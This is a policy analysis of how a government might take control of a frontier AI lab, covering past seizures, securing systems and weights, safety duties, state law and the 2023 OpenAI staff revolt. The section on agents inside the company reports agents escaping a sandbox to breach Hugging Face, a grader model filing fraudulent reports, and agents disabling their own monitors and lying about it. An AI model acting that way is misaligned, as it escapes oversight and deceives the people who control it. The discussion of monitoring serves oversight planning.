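A government could avoid a sudden conversion by building the public structure alongside the private one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs through a public-private partnership, which would begin with a pilot project and absorb other projects later. That would give the government time to find out who is willing to work for it, but it would not help a government that has to take over a lab at short notice.

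### When the managers oppose the takeover

In most of these cases, the workforce stayed after control changed hands, often with the same managers. But at Inglewood, in the coalfields and at Scunthorpe, the people running the site had something to gain from the government taking control. There is less evidence from cases where they didn't want the government to take over.

The best-known example is Montgomery Ward, a Chicago retailer whose chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to follow a War Labor Board order to extend a union contract. The government seized the company's Chicago facilities in April 1944, and soldiers carried Avery out of his office. The government returned the facilities about two weeks later, but the dispute continued, and in December the Army took over Ward's properties in seven cities. Avery still refused to cooperate. A district judge ruled against the seizure in January 1945,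 an appeals court reversed the ruling in June, and the Army stayed until October. The shops kept trading throughout, but the Army held only part of the business, and Avery ran the rest while fighting the seizure in court.

In 1942 the Army seized S. A. Woods, a Boston machinery maker, after the company's management defied the same board. The Army brought in another company to run the plant, which it could do because other firms knew how to make similar goods.

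Executives who oppose a state takeover may still run the company for the state. When Truman seized most of the steel industry in April 1952, his order made the companies' presidents operating managers for the government. They obeyed under protest and sued, although running a mill for the government for two months was much like running it for their shareholders. Steel production largely continued until the Supreme Court ruled against Truman on June 2, and the workers then went on strike.

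The takeover at Scunthorpe was also hostile to the owner, Jingye, but the local managers supported it. Charlotte Brumpton-Childs, a union official and former steelworker, told the Public Accounts Committee that the managers had worked with the unions and officials to make sure ministers understood that closure was imminent. Bickerton also praised the managers' support. The government could lock out the owner because the people who knew how to run the furnaces supported the government.

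The pattern holds fairly well when only the owners object. It can also hold when the top executives object, if the next layer of managers cooperates or the work is routine. None of these cases tests what happens when the people who object also have the scarce knowledge.

The founders of a frontier lab can be large shareholders, senior managers and technical leaders all at once, and they hired many of the people below them. Dario Amodei's refusal to drop Anthropic's two usage restrictions in February 2026 shows that a lab's chief executive may resist on principle, at considerable commercial risk. Some of his senior researchers would presumably feel the same way. If so, a government that removed him would be looking for a deputy to replace him among people who agreed with him.

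Reluctant compliance would also be harder to spot at an AI lab than at a steelworks. Scunthorpe's managers reported tons produced against a weekly plan and how many days of raw materials were left. A lab can report whether its service is running, but it has no weekly figure for whether a researcher has stopped suggesting good ideas.

The right model therefore depends on both the goal and the managers' attitude. An administrator could probably run a freeze even if the executives were hostile, because a freeze needs few staff and they are fairly easy to replace. To maintain the service, the administrator would also need a few willing deputies in operations. To continue development, the government needs the technical leaders' consent, which it is most likely to get by leaving them in charge under a short list of orders. A contractor formed by the staff could take over later.

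The government would like to know before a takeover which managers would serve under it. It evidently knew this at British Steel, where Bell and Coulson were in place within two days. But at a hostile lab, it can't ask the deputies without the executives finding out. If it doesn't ask, an administrator may arrive with full legal powers but no managers to carry out orders.

### The national-laboratory proposal and its critics

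In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders offered the most specific plan for public management in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. The plan would apply only if the companies failed in the financial markets, and it would split each company in two. One part would develop models and products, operating like a national laboratory under congressional oversight. The other would provide computing and operate like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners, nationwide distribution and regulated rates.

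The plan is easier to carry out when the company is failing, because managers have less reason to resist and staff whose shares are worthless have less to lose. The Scunthorpe takeover is good evidence for this situation, since British Steel was losing money and its workers faced closure, but it is much weaker evidence about seizing a thriving lab.

For the research half, the proposal conflates two of the models in the table. Schneier and Sanders want the companies to become government agencies with pay in line with the civil service, and they cite the national laboratories as a precedent. But contractors operate all but one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, so most of their scientists are not civil servants. The precedent therefore supports public ownership of a research organization much more strongly than it supports putting the researchers on the government payroll.

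The computing half of the plan would work better for maintaining a service than for continuing development. Serving existing models to customers resembles running a utility, because demand is fairly steady, customers pay for what they use and reliability matters most. Training, however, requires research engineers to work closely with the cluster's operators when something fails. Regional owners who answered to local customers would also have little reason to give up a whole cluster for an experiment that might not work. The plan would need a separate training cluster controlled by the laboratory and an agreement on how usage data from the utilities would reach the researchers.

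Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute's main practical objection is that officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical solutions to develop. He thinks markets reveal what works by letting many companies try different things. Much of this argument concerns the whole industry. If the government took over one lab and left the others alone, competition would continue, and the seized lab could still copy what worked elsewhere.

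Thierer's point about technical choices does bear on whether the lab could be run. Officials don't make those choices in every state takeover. For example, the coal administrators didn't choose which seams to dig, and the Department of Energy leaves much of the science to its contractors. But officials who control funding can be drawn into technical decisions even when nobody intends it. At British Steel, the Treasury approved each transfer of funds separately, according to the National Audit Office. That was workable for ore and wages, but in a lab, allocating chips to experiments amounts to choosing the technical direction, and researchers do it constantly. If each allocation needed a civil servant's approval, Thierer would be right about the result.

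A government could reduce the danger by giving the lab a compute budget for several months at a time and keeping only the largest decisions for itself. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, to approve each new model. Such a board could oversee the company under any of the four management models. It would have to recruit from the small group of experts that the labs are competing for, and some of the best-qualified candidates would be the managers the government had just overruled.

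## Taking over the systems and safety duties without stopping them

A statute or court order can give an administrator the right to run a lab's computers, but somebody who already has access must let the administrator in. The people with access keep the service running, guard the weights and investigate signs of misuse. Locking them out immediately makes theft or sabotage less likely but an outage more likely. Officials therefore need to secure the systems in a sequence that keeps them working.

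### The San Francisco network lockout of 2008

In July 2008, San Francisco owned a computer network that it couldn't operate. The network, FiberWAN, carried 60 percent of the city's business for about 60 departments, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A city locked out of its own data network*. Terry Childs, a senior engineer, had helped build it. eWeek reported that several years of downsizing had left him on call practically all the time and effectively in sole charge of the network.

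When the city was about to reassign him, Childs refused to hand over the passwords. He claimed that some of the network's configurations were his intellectual property and that the passwords might leak, as Shaw Law Group's *Court of Appeal* (2013) explains. Police arrested him and a judge set bail at $5 million, but he kept refusing until July 21, when Mayor Gavin Newsom came to the jail and Childs gave him the passwords.

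Dark Reading's *Former IT Admin Gets Four Years* reported that the network kept running for all 12 days of the lockout. But Childs had taken the backup configurations as well as the passwords, according to Courthouse News' *Man Behind S.F. System Lockout Deemed Guilty*. The appeals court found that the city couldn't appoint another administrator, remove Childs's access, connect new departments or monitor the network's integrity. In CRN's *SF 'Network Hijacker' Has Bail Plea Rejected*, a prosecutor also alleged that Childs had set up four key devices so that a power cut would devastate the network.

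The district attorney's office then made the mistake of filing user names and passwords as a court exhibit (Preimesberger, 2008, *San Francisco Network Passwords Spilled by Prosecutors*). Whatever Childs's motives were, his worry about leaks had some basis.

A jury convicted Childs in 2010. He received a four-year sentence and had to pay nearly $1.5 million in restitution, according to ABA Journal's *Password-hoarding computer engineer was properly convicted, appeals court says*. He conceded that he might owe $380,000 of that for the lockout itself. The other $1.1 million, nearly three times as much, was for security work afterwards to restore confidence in the network.

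A frontier lab has many administrators, so a single holdout would probably matter less than Childs did. But a lab's software changes much faster than a city network, and a lab has more to steal. The lab could keep serving customers for days while its new managers could not patch the service or see who was copying the weights.

### The order of work

No government has yet done this at a frontier lab, so the sequence below is based on how such systems work and on what went wrong in San Francisco.

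| When | Step | Risk of being too strict | Risk of being too lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hours | Find out who holds administrator rights | Questions alert anyone who plans to take something | One resignation locks the state out of a system |
| First hours | Put the weights under joint custody | A slow approver delays an urgent repair | One insider can copy or delete them |
| First day | Halt risky changes | The halt blocks security fixes too | Someone slips in a harmful change |
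| First day onward | Keep the on-call operators at work | Operators under suspicion resign, and faults go unrepaired | A hostile operator keeps full access |
| First week | List the AI agents and whose instructions they follow | Stopping an agent halts work that nobody knew it did | Agents keep carrying out former managers' orders |
| Second week onward | Change credentials | Programs that rely on an old key fail | Former staff and forgotten programs can still get in |

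Administrator rights are spread across the login system, cloud accounts, code repositories, domain registrations and the service that stores encryption keys, and an organization chart won't show who holds them. Some are held by employees of the cloud provider. Officials should ask at least two people to show that they can log in to each system as administrators. If only one person can, that person is in Childs's position, and the lab needs a second administrator for that system before any dispute with the first.

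To protect the weights, officials can build on controls that a lab already has. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes encryption, detailed logs and a rule that several people must approve access to unreleased weights. A government could add its own custodian to the approvers, so that neither the government nor the lab could export or delete the weights alone. The rule shouldn't cover routine loading, because the serving clusters need to load copies at any hour. A sealed backup at another site would protect against deletion, but it would add another copy that could be stolen.

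A halt on risky changes would cover training runs, new releases, bulk exports, changes to permissions and the deletion of logs. Security patches and repairs would continue if a second engineer approved each one. Whether training runs restart would depend on the goal the government has chosen.

The on-call operators are engineers who take turns being reachable day and night to fix faults. The company couldn't run for long without them, and they could do more damage than almost anyone else in it. Officials should tell them within the first hour that they still have their jobs and access. Copying the system logs to storage the operators can't alter gives the state some protection without interfering with their work.

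If there is evidence that a particular person is stealing the weights, officials should cut off that person's access at once, even if doing so causes an outage. Parekh puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion, or about $220 million a day. Suppose a government values sole possession of the weights at $20 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration. By this rough calculation, a lockout certain to cause a one-day outage would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of theft by a little over one percentage point.

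The same calculation doesn't justify locking everyone out. A blanket lockout removes the people who would notice a theft, so it might not lower the risk at all. The outage could also last much longer than a day if the engineers who know how to end it have gone home without working accounts.

### AI agents inside the company

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task with little or no human involvement. Labs run many of them, and a takeover doesn't change the instructions they already have. An agent may keep working on a task for a manager who has resigned. For each agent, officials need to know its task, who assigned it, which accounts it can use and whether anyone is monitoring it.

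OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best evidence that this work needs attentive people. In July the company was testing models' hacking skills in an environment that it meant to isolate from the internet. Agents got out, passed messages to one another through an internal service and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant that activity was.

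OpenAI had software that monitored agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on those tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI missed the early signs even with its own managers and a full staff. A lab with new managers and departing employees would be more likely to lose track of a warning that only one team had seen.

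In September OpenAI began publishing cases of its AI agents going rogue. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the disclosure framework as voluntary. By October 16 the company had listed 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most took place in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In one case, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports. A lab therefore can't simply hand supervision to another model when its staff leave.

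Two cases from early October are especially relevant to a takeover. An agent repairing a testing system turned off alerts to the security team because someone had told it during an earlier task not to send messages. Another agent removed its own monitor while moving a program, then told the user it hadn't, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

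OpenAI doesn't yet know whether these agents followed instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring. Either explanation should worry an administrator. In the first days of a takeover, officials would issue broad orders in a hurry, such as a ban on outside messages, and an agent could take such an order as permission to silence an alarm. Orders to agents should state that monitoring must stay on, and a person should check that it does.

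These incidents don't show how likely agents in general are to misbehave, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and the July tests ran with reduced safeguards. When OpenAI repeated similar tests with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in some comparisons. Internal research systems probably need closer supervision than the public service, even though an outage in them would attract less attention.

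Some agents may be doing work the service depends on, so turning them all off could disrupt it. A reasonable compromise is to pause the agents nobody can account for, one group at a time, while an operator watches for faults. Somebody also has to inspect what an agent did before it stopped. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, warns that an agent may finish an action before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo the action.

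### Changing credentials last

Credentials include passwords and the keys that programs use to reach other programs. Staff often don't know everything that depends on an old key until they cancel it and something fails. This is the main reason to wait until the lab has a list of its administrators and agents before changing credentials across the lab.

Changing credentials early can also give officials false confidence. On July 8, OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that its agents had misused and revoked the agents' credentials. This accomplished little because nobody yet understood how the agents were using the system, and they regained internet access by another route the same day.

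Staff can change credentials in stages, starting with the accounts of people who have left and accounts that nobody uses. Employees' accounts come next, one team at a time, and then the keys that programs use, one service at a time. Keeping an old key valid until the new one works prevents most outages, though it gives an intruder a little longer to use the old key. The keys that encrypt the weights should come last, after a rehearsal on a spare copy, because losing them would make the weights unreadable. The new credentials should stay out of the court papers.

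### Safety duties that continue in a freeze

Even a government that wanted no new models and no public service would still have work to do every day.

| Duty | What remains in a freeze | How easily the state could replace the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse detection | Screening requests from the few remaining users | Fairly easily for fraud, with difficulty for weapons expertise |
| Monitoring of agents | Investigating alerts about every agent still running | With great difficulty |
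| Incident response | Having someone reachable at any hour who can stop a system | Easily, but newcomers take time to learn the systems |
| Patching | Fixing flaws in the software around the models | Fairly easily |
| Protection of the weights | Guarding keys, access logs and buildings | Fairly easily |

If safety staff left early, agent monitoring would probably be the first duty to run short of people. Security engineers are fairly easy to recruit, but far fewer people can read an agent's record and judge whether it has made an innocent mistake or is working around its controls. Many of those who can are alignment researchers, the group jhallard expects to leave first.

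AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* describes a model that reviews the full record of each agent session, rates its severity within 30 minutes of the session ending, and alerts safety and security staff to possible problems. The staff then have to decide what to do. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has expected responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A newcomer who doesn't know the system would have to pause almost every activity that triggers a severe alert, or start ignoring the rule.

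Just a few departures can leave a small team unable to staff a post around the clock. Keeping one qualified person on duty at all times takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A team of six that loses two members can no longer cover the post without overtime. Incident response has the same problem, but a lab can more easily borrow responders from a security firm.

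After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It also redirected staff to security and alignment. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A state-run lab that was losing staff could do something similar, and run only as many agents as its remaining monitors could supervise. That is easiest in a freeze, when few agents have to run. If development continued, this limit would slow the research, and officials would be tempted to let more agents run than the monitors could supervise.

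Officials would also have to find out who actually does each job. OpenAI's undated framework gives its head of preparedness a part in updating the safety rules. But according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, in August 2026 and gave the team's duties to other groups. An administrator relying on the framework could look for a team that no longer exists.

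### Who would answer to California and New York

Some of these duties are also legal obligations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

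New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter reporting deadline. From January 1, 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's is the same for a first violation but rises to $3 million for later ones.

A lab that loses staff could breach its own framework. If the framework requires monitoring that the lab no longer has the people to do, the managers must find replacements or adopt weaker rules. California requires them to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. They may black out passages for national security, but they have to describe what they removed and why.

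Responsibility for these duties depends on how the government runs the company. If it leaves the managers in place or appoints an administrator, the company remains responsible. OpenAI's framework names one of its companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC, as responsible for complying with the California law. That company would pay any fine, even if a federal official had ordered the breach.

The laws apply less clearly to a contractor. Both define a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A contractor that only served or guarded existing models might fall outside that definition, while the old company, which did train them, would no longer control them. A court might stretch the definition to cover the contractor, but officials couldn't count on it.

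A government department might not have to comply with either New York's or California's law. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, defines a person as an individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Both laws exclude lawful federal activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer, so the federal government might be able to override some duties by contract. Even without these clauses, states generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress agrees.

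A long freeze would weaken the penalties too. Frontier developers of any size must report incidents, but both states reserve these fines for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A lab that earned nothing for a full calendar year would fall below that threshold unless its affiliates' revenue kept it above. It would still have to report an incident, but neither state could impose these fines if it didn't.

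The laws would also miss much of what OpenAI disclosed in 2026. A critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can qualify only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agent that lied about removing its monitor may not meet that test. Europe's rules have a similar gap. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, they set reporting deadlines only for security breaches and serious harm, and the incident in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with their own messages fitted neither category. New management could therefore stop publishing most such cases without breaking these laws.

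Employees might then be the main source of information for people outside the lab. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against staff who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. In a federal takeover, the federal authority might be running the lab, so the attorney general would be the more independent choice. As with the reporting duties, it is doubtful whether this protection would bind a federal department.

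A government could settle much of this in the takeover order by naming the person responsible for each duty and requiring reports on the existing deadlines, whether or not state law still applied. New York will require something close to this. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer must file a statement naming three contacts and renew it whenever ownership of the model changes. The fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, but officials who completed the statement would at least have to decide who the contacts are.

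## What the OpenAI crisis of November 2023 shows about staff leverage

A takeover order can name the person responsible for each duty, but it can't make them stay. The closest a frontier lab has come to losing almost its whole staff was in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within five days. No government took part, but the board was in much the same position as a state after a takeover, because it had full legal authority over the company and very little control over its employees.

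Many of the details came out only in 2025 and 2026, through Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. (A jury decided in May 2026 that he had sued too late.) GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, notes that they are a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. Microsoft was also a defendant, so the selection may exaggerate Microsoft's influence on events. The times and figures seem more trustworthy, since most come from messages that participants sent during the crisis.

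### The five days

OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, and its independent directors held no shares. On Thursday, November 16, four of the six directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Murati got less than a day's notice. The four directors were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

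Around noon on Friday in San Francisco, the directors told Altman he was dismissed and published a statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. In it, OpenAI (2023) also predicted a seamless transition and said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, would step down as board chairman but keep his job. Brockman resigned within hours. Jakub Pachocki, who led research, and a few other researchers resigned that night. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor with about $13 billion committed, learned of the dismissal from Murati 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did.

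By 8:25 on Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., for Altman and anyone who followed him. They planned to file them when the state office opened on Monday. Chief executive Satya Nadella tried to assure Microsoft's customers that service would continue, Courthouse News reports.

Altman believed for most of the weekend that the directors wanted him back. But on Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Efrati reports in *Dozens of Staffers Quit OpenAI After Sutskever Says Altman Won’t Return* that Sutskever told the staff Altman would not return, and that dozens of them announced internally that they were quitting. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, "together with colleagues".

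On Monday the staff sent the directors a letter demanding that they reinstate Altman and resign. The signatories wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone. FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signatures from roughly 770 employees, and Fortune (2023) reported about 700. By the end of the day the count had reached 747, or 97 percent of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press (2023) obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.

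The directors still held out on Tuesday morning, while Altman discussed possible new directors with Nadella and other Microsoft executives by text message. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Its members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. The investigation concluded in March 2024 that his behavior had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

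### What made the threat credible

A threat to quit was not enough by itself to move the directors. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that in the early hours of Monday, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Toner had told the executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission, as Sutskever confirmed in an October 2025 deposition. If the directors thought Altman was the wrong person to control advanced AI, they could prefer a company with no staff to one he ran.

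Microsoft's offer removed that choice. If the staff moved there together, they would carry on much the same work under Altman, and the nonprofit would have no say in it. Toner testified that the offer changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the mission, and that it "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat to leave (Luciano-Adams 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

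Very few companies could have made a comparable offer. Microsoft already ran the data centers that OpenAI used. It also had exclusive rights to commercialize OpenAI's technology and the right to place 20 of its engineers at OpenAI. Nadella acknowledged that this would make one in ten of OpenAI's engineers Microsoft employees. Staff who moved would therefore have found familiar computers and probably some familiar colleagues. Siegler points out in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI* that Microsoft didn't need to negotiate a license. Salesforce also offered OpenAI's staff jobs (Fortune, 2023), but it had none of these rights.

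According to the same report, Altman's move to Microsoft wasn't settled, and he and Brockman were still willing to return to OpenAI. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing". He was more afraid that the staff would go to Microsoft's competitors. So the offer was partly a bargaining position, but he had a strong reason to honor it if the bargaining failed.

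The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading an offer to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and nobody had yet received any money. Fortune (2023) judged that the deal would almost certainly fail without Altman. SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that each key employee's profit units, OpenAI's equivalent of shares, would be worth $10 million or more.

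The lost sale gave staff good reason to demand Altman's return, but resigning over it made little sense because they could lose their shares altogether. Microsoft could solve that problem by paying for the shares. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Altman and Nadella that this would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested stake. The lower figure averages about $32 million per employee, although the stakes were very unequal. On Tuesday Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised to match the pay of anyone who came. Nadella acknowledged the $29 billion figure in court but denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026).

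Altman and Brockman gave the staff somebody to follow. Without them, 770 people would have had to agree on a destination and a leader while also arguing with the board. Instead, they could name both in their letter. The directors had fired Altman but could not stop him from talking to his former employees, his investors or his interim successor.

Speed was the directors' biggest problem. Microsoft had a company ready for the staff about 32 hours after Altman's dismissal, before the directors had given the staff a convincing reason for dismissing him. Toner later testified that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). A pattern takes time to explain, and people who know the details may not want to be named. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the directors lacked experience.

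The board also hadn't secured Murati's support. She had supplied Sutskever with much of the evidence against Altman, but according to Toner she would serve as interim CEO only if the board could legitimize its decision. Toner thought Murati's own endorsement would have legitimized it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The board made things worse by replacing her, and the staff letter, quoted at length in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, lists her replacement among its complaints.

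### Loyalty, money and peer pressure

Loyalty best explains Friday's resignations. Pachocki and the others resigned before Microsoft had offered them anything and before they knew whether colleagues would follow. That night many more researchers told Altman and Brockman that they would resign, according to an email from Scott published by Internal Tech Emails. Some signatories of Monday's letter also took a risk. Reiichiro Nakano, for example, was in the United States on an H-1B visa, which depends on having an employer. He wrote in a post collected by Search Engine Journal that many colleagues in a similar position had signed and that he was confident somebody would take care of them. He may have been trusting Altman, his colleagues or Microsoft's lawyers.

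But the people who signed weren't necessarily loyal to Altman. Murati and Sutskever both signed, although they had provided the case against him. Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he changed sides because he felt that otherwise "the company would be destroyed" (CTech). Other people with doubts about Altman may have reasoned the same way. Altman's return didn't keep either of them for long. Sutskever left about six months later, and in September 2024 Murati said she was leaving, along with the vice president of research, Barret Zoph, and another research leader (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*).

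Money is hard to isolate as a motive for signing. Nearly everyone had signed by Monday night, and Scott didn't publicly promise to match their pay until Tuesday, so his promise can't explain the signatures. But signing was also the easiest way to rescue the share sale, so an employee who cared only about Altman and one who cared only about the sale would both have signed. Sutskever said under oath that he hadn't been worried about losing his equity. That is some evidence against a purely financial explanation, but he was speaking two years later, and someone with a stake of around $4 billion may worry less than a colleague waiting for a first large payment.

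Peer pressure almost certainly led some employees to sign the letter. Hundreds had posted hearts online to support Altman, many with the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", so colleagues could see who had joined in and who hadn't. By Monday night only about 23 people had not signed. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman, though she had reason to stress this as one of the directors who lost. An employee told Fortune on Monday that the mood among the staff was congenial, but an anxious minority was unlikely to say otherwise in public that day. Pressure probably mattered much more for the last 200 people who signed than for the first 200.

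A government could address some of these motives more easily than others. It could pay staff cash to make up for a lost share sale, but money wouldn't restore their trust in the leadership. Peer pressure would probably push staff toward whichever side they expected to win.

### A simple model of leaving together

A coordination model helps explain how a letter signed by a few hundred employees can end up signed by nearly all of them. The model's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured what OpenAI's staff would have gained or lost.

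Let *s* be the share of colleagues who leave. Suppose leaving is worth 60 + 40*s* to each employee, because a new job is better if old colleagues come along. Staying is worth 100 − 100*s*, because the company gets less useful and less pleasant to work for as it empties. Staying is then better by 100 to 60 if nobody else leaves, but leaving is better by 100 to 0 if everybody else does.

The tipping point comes where the two values are equal. Setting 60 + 40*s* = 100 − 100*s* gives 140*s* = 40, so *s* is about 29 percent, which at OpenAI would have been 220 of the 770 employees. Employees do better to stay until more than that number leave, after which each departure gives the remaining staff another reason to go.

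Now suppose a state blocks staff from moving together to one employer. People can still leave, but they have to go to different employers, so leaving is worth only 40 + 10*s*. Setting that equal to 100 − 100*s* gives 110*s* = 60, and the tipping point rises to about 55 percent, or 420 people.

| Share of colleagues leaving | Value of staying | Value of leaving if a joint move is possible | Value of leaving if the state blocks it |
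|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 20% | 80 | 68 | 42 |
| 40% | 60 | 76 | 44 |
| 60% | 40 | 84 | 46 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The block matters most in the middle of the table. When 40 percent are leaving, the rest would follow if they could move together but would stay if they had to scatter. When 60 percent are leaving, the rest follow either way. With the block in place, everyone would then end up with 50 instead of the 100 they would all have had by staying. So a block makes a collapse less likely, but a large enough shock can still cause one.

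People act on the share of colleagues they expect to leave, because nobody knows the real share in advance. A public letter with a rising count of signatures is a very effective way to change that expectation. Even if employees assumed that many of the 747 signatories were bluffing, they would reach the first tipping point if they expected just 29 percent of them (220 people) to follow through. If a joint move were blocked, they would need to expect 56 percent. A letter can therefore start a walkout even if most signatories had no firm intention of leaving.

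The model also leaves out differences between employees. Pachocki evidently didn't need to see anyone else leave first, while some people would have stayed even if nearly everyone else had left. A few early leavers can persuade slightly more cautious colleagues, who then persuade others. Without early leavers, a company may stay intact even though most of its staff are unhappy.

### How many would have left

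OpenAI's staff threatened to leave but never had to, which is the main limit on what a government can learn from the crisis. The 747 people who signed the letter said that they "may choose to resign", at a time when signing seemed likely to get Altman back. Their number doesn't show how many would have turned up for work at Microsoft.

Some people did act before the letter. Some resigned on Friday, and dozens announced on Sunday night that they were quitting. Even if 60 people had left, that would have been 8 percent of the staff, well below either tipping point in the model. Altman returned before anyone could find out whether Monday's letter would have led more people to leave.

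There were reasons to think many employees would have left. Nadella had a financial interest in judging the danger correctly, and he thought it serious enough to prepare an offer worth tens of billions of dollars. Toner, who had most reason to dismiss the threat, also found it credible. But each employee would have had to resign, sign a contract with Microsoft and wait for its lawyers to work out what OpenAI profit units were worth, and some would surely have changed their minds. It is as defensible to estimate that half the staff would have left as nine-tenths, and losing half would have wrecked OpenAI's research for a long time.

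### How a government's position would differ

A government could resist a staff walkout in some ways that OpenAI's directors could not. It could pressure the company offering the staff jobs, for instance by making federal contracts conditional on not hiring them as a group. The law limits how far any state can go in forcing employees to keep working, but the offer in 2023 came from Microsoft, a single large company with a lot of government business. An official with the power to stop that offer could have considerably weakened the staff's threat to leave.

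The block would have to cover more than one employer. Nadella testified that he didn't want Altman and Brockman to start a competing company or recruiters to lure away the employees. Siegler notes that the leaders of Google and Meta were calling the two men. Murati asked Nadella to show support publicly so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, who had founded xAI that year. If Microsoft had withdrawn, many of the staff could have found jobs at other companies.

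Scattering can also be worse for the government than a joint move. A team that moves together could in principle come back together, as Microsoft's would-be recruits did when the crisis ended, but a team spread over five companies probably couldn't. For a government that wants development to continue, a block therefore makes a mass departure less likely but more damaging if it happens.

A government could also offer money and wait. In the model, if it blocks a joint move and makes staying worth 20 points more, the tipping point rises from 55 to about 73 percent. OpenAI's directors had nothing comparable to offer, because the share sale depended on the chief executive they had dismissed, and they gave in the day after the letter. A government that could pay salaries for months might let the deadline pass and see who resigned. Waiting would expose a bluff, but it would also give competitors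 time to make individual offers, and officials' silence might remind staff of the directors' failure to explain themselves in 2023.

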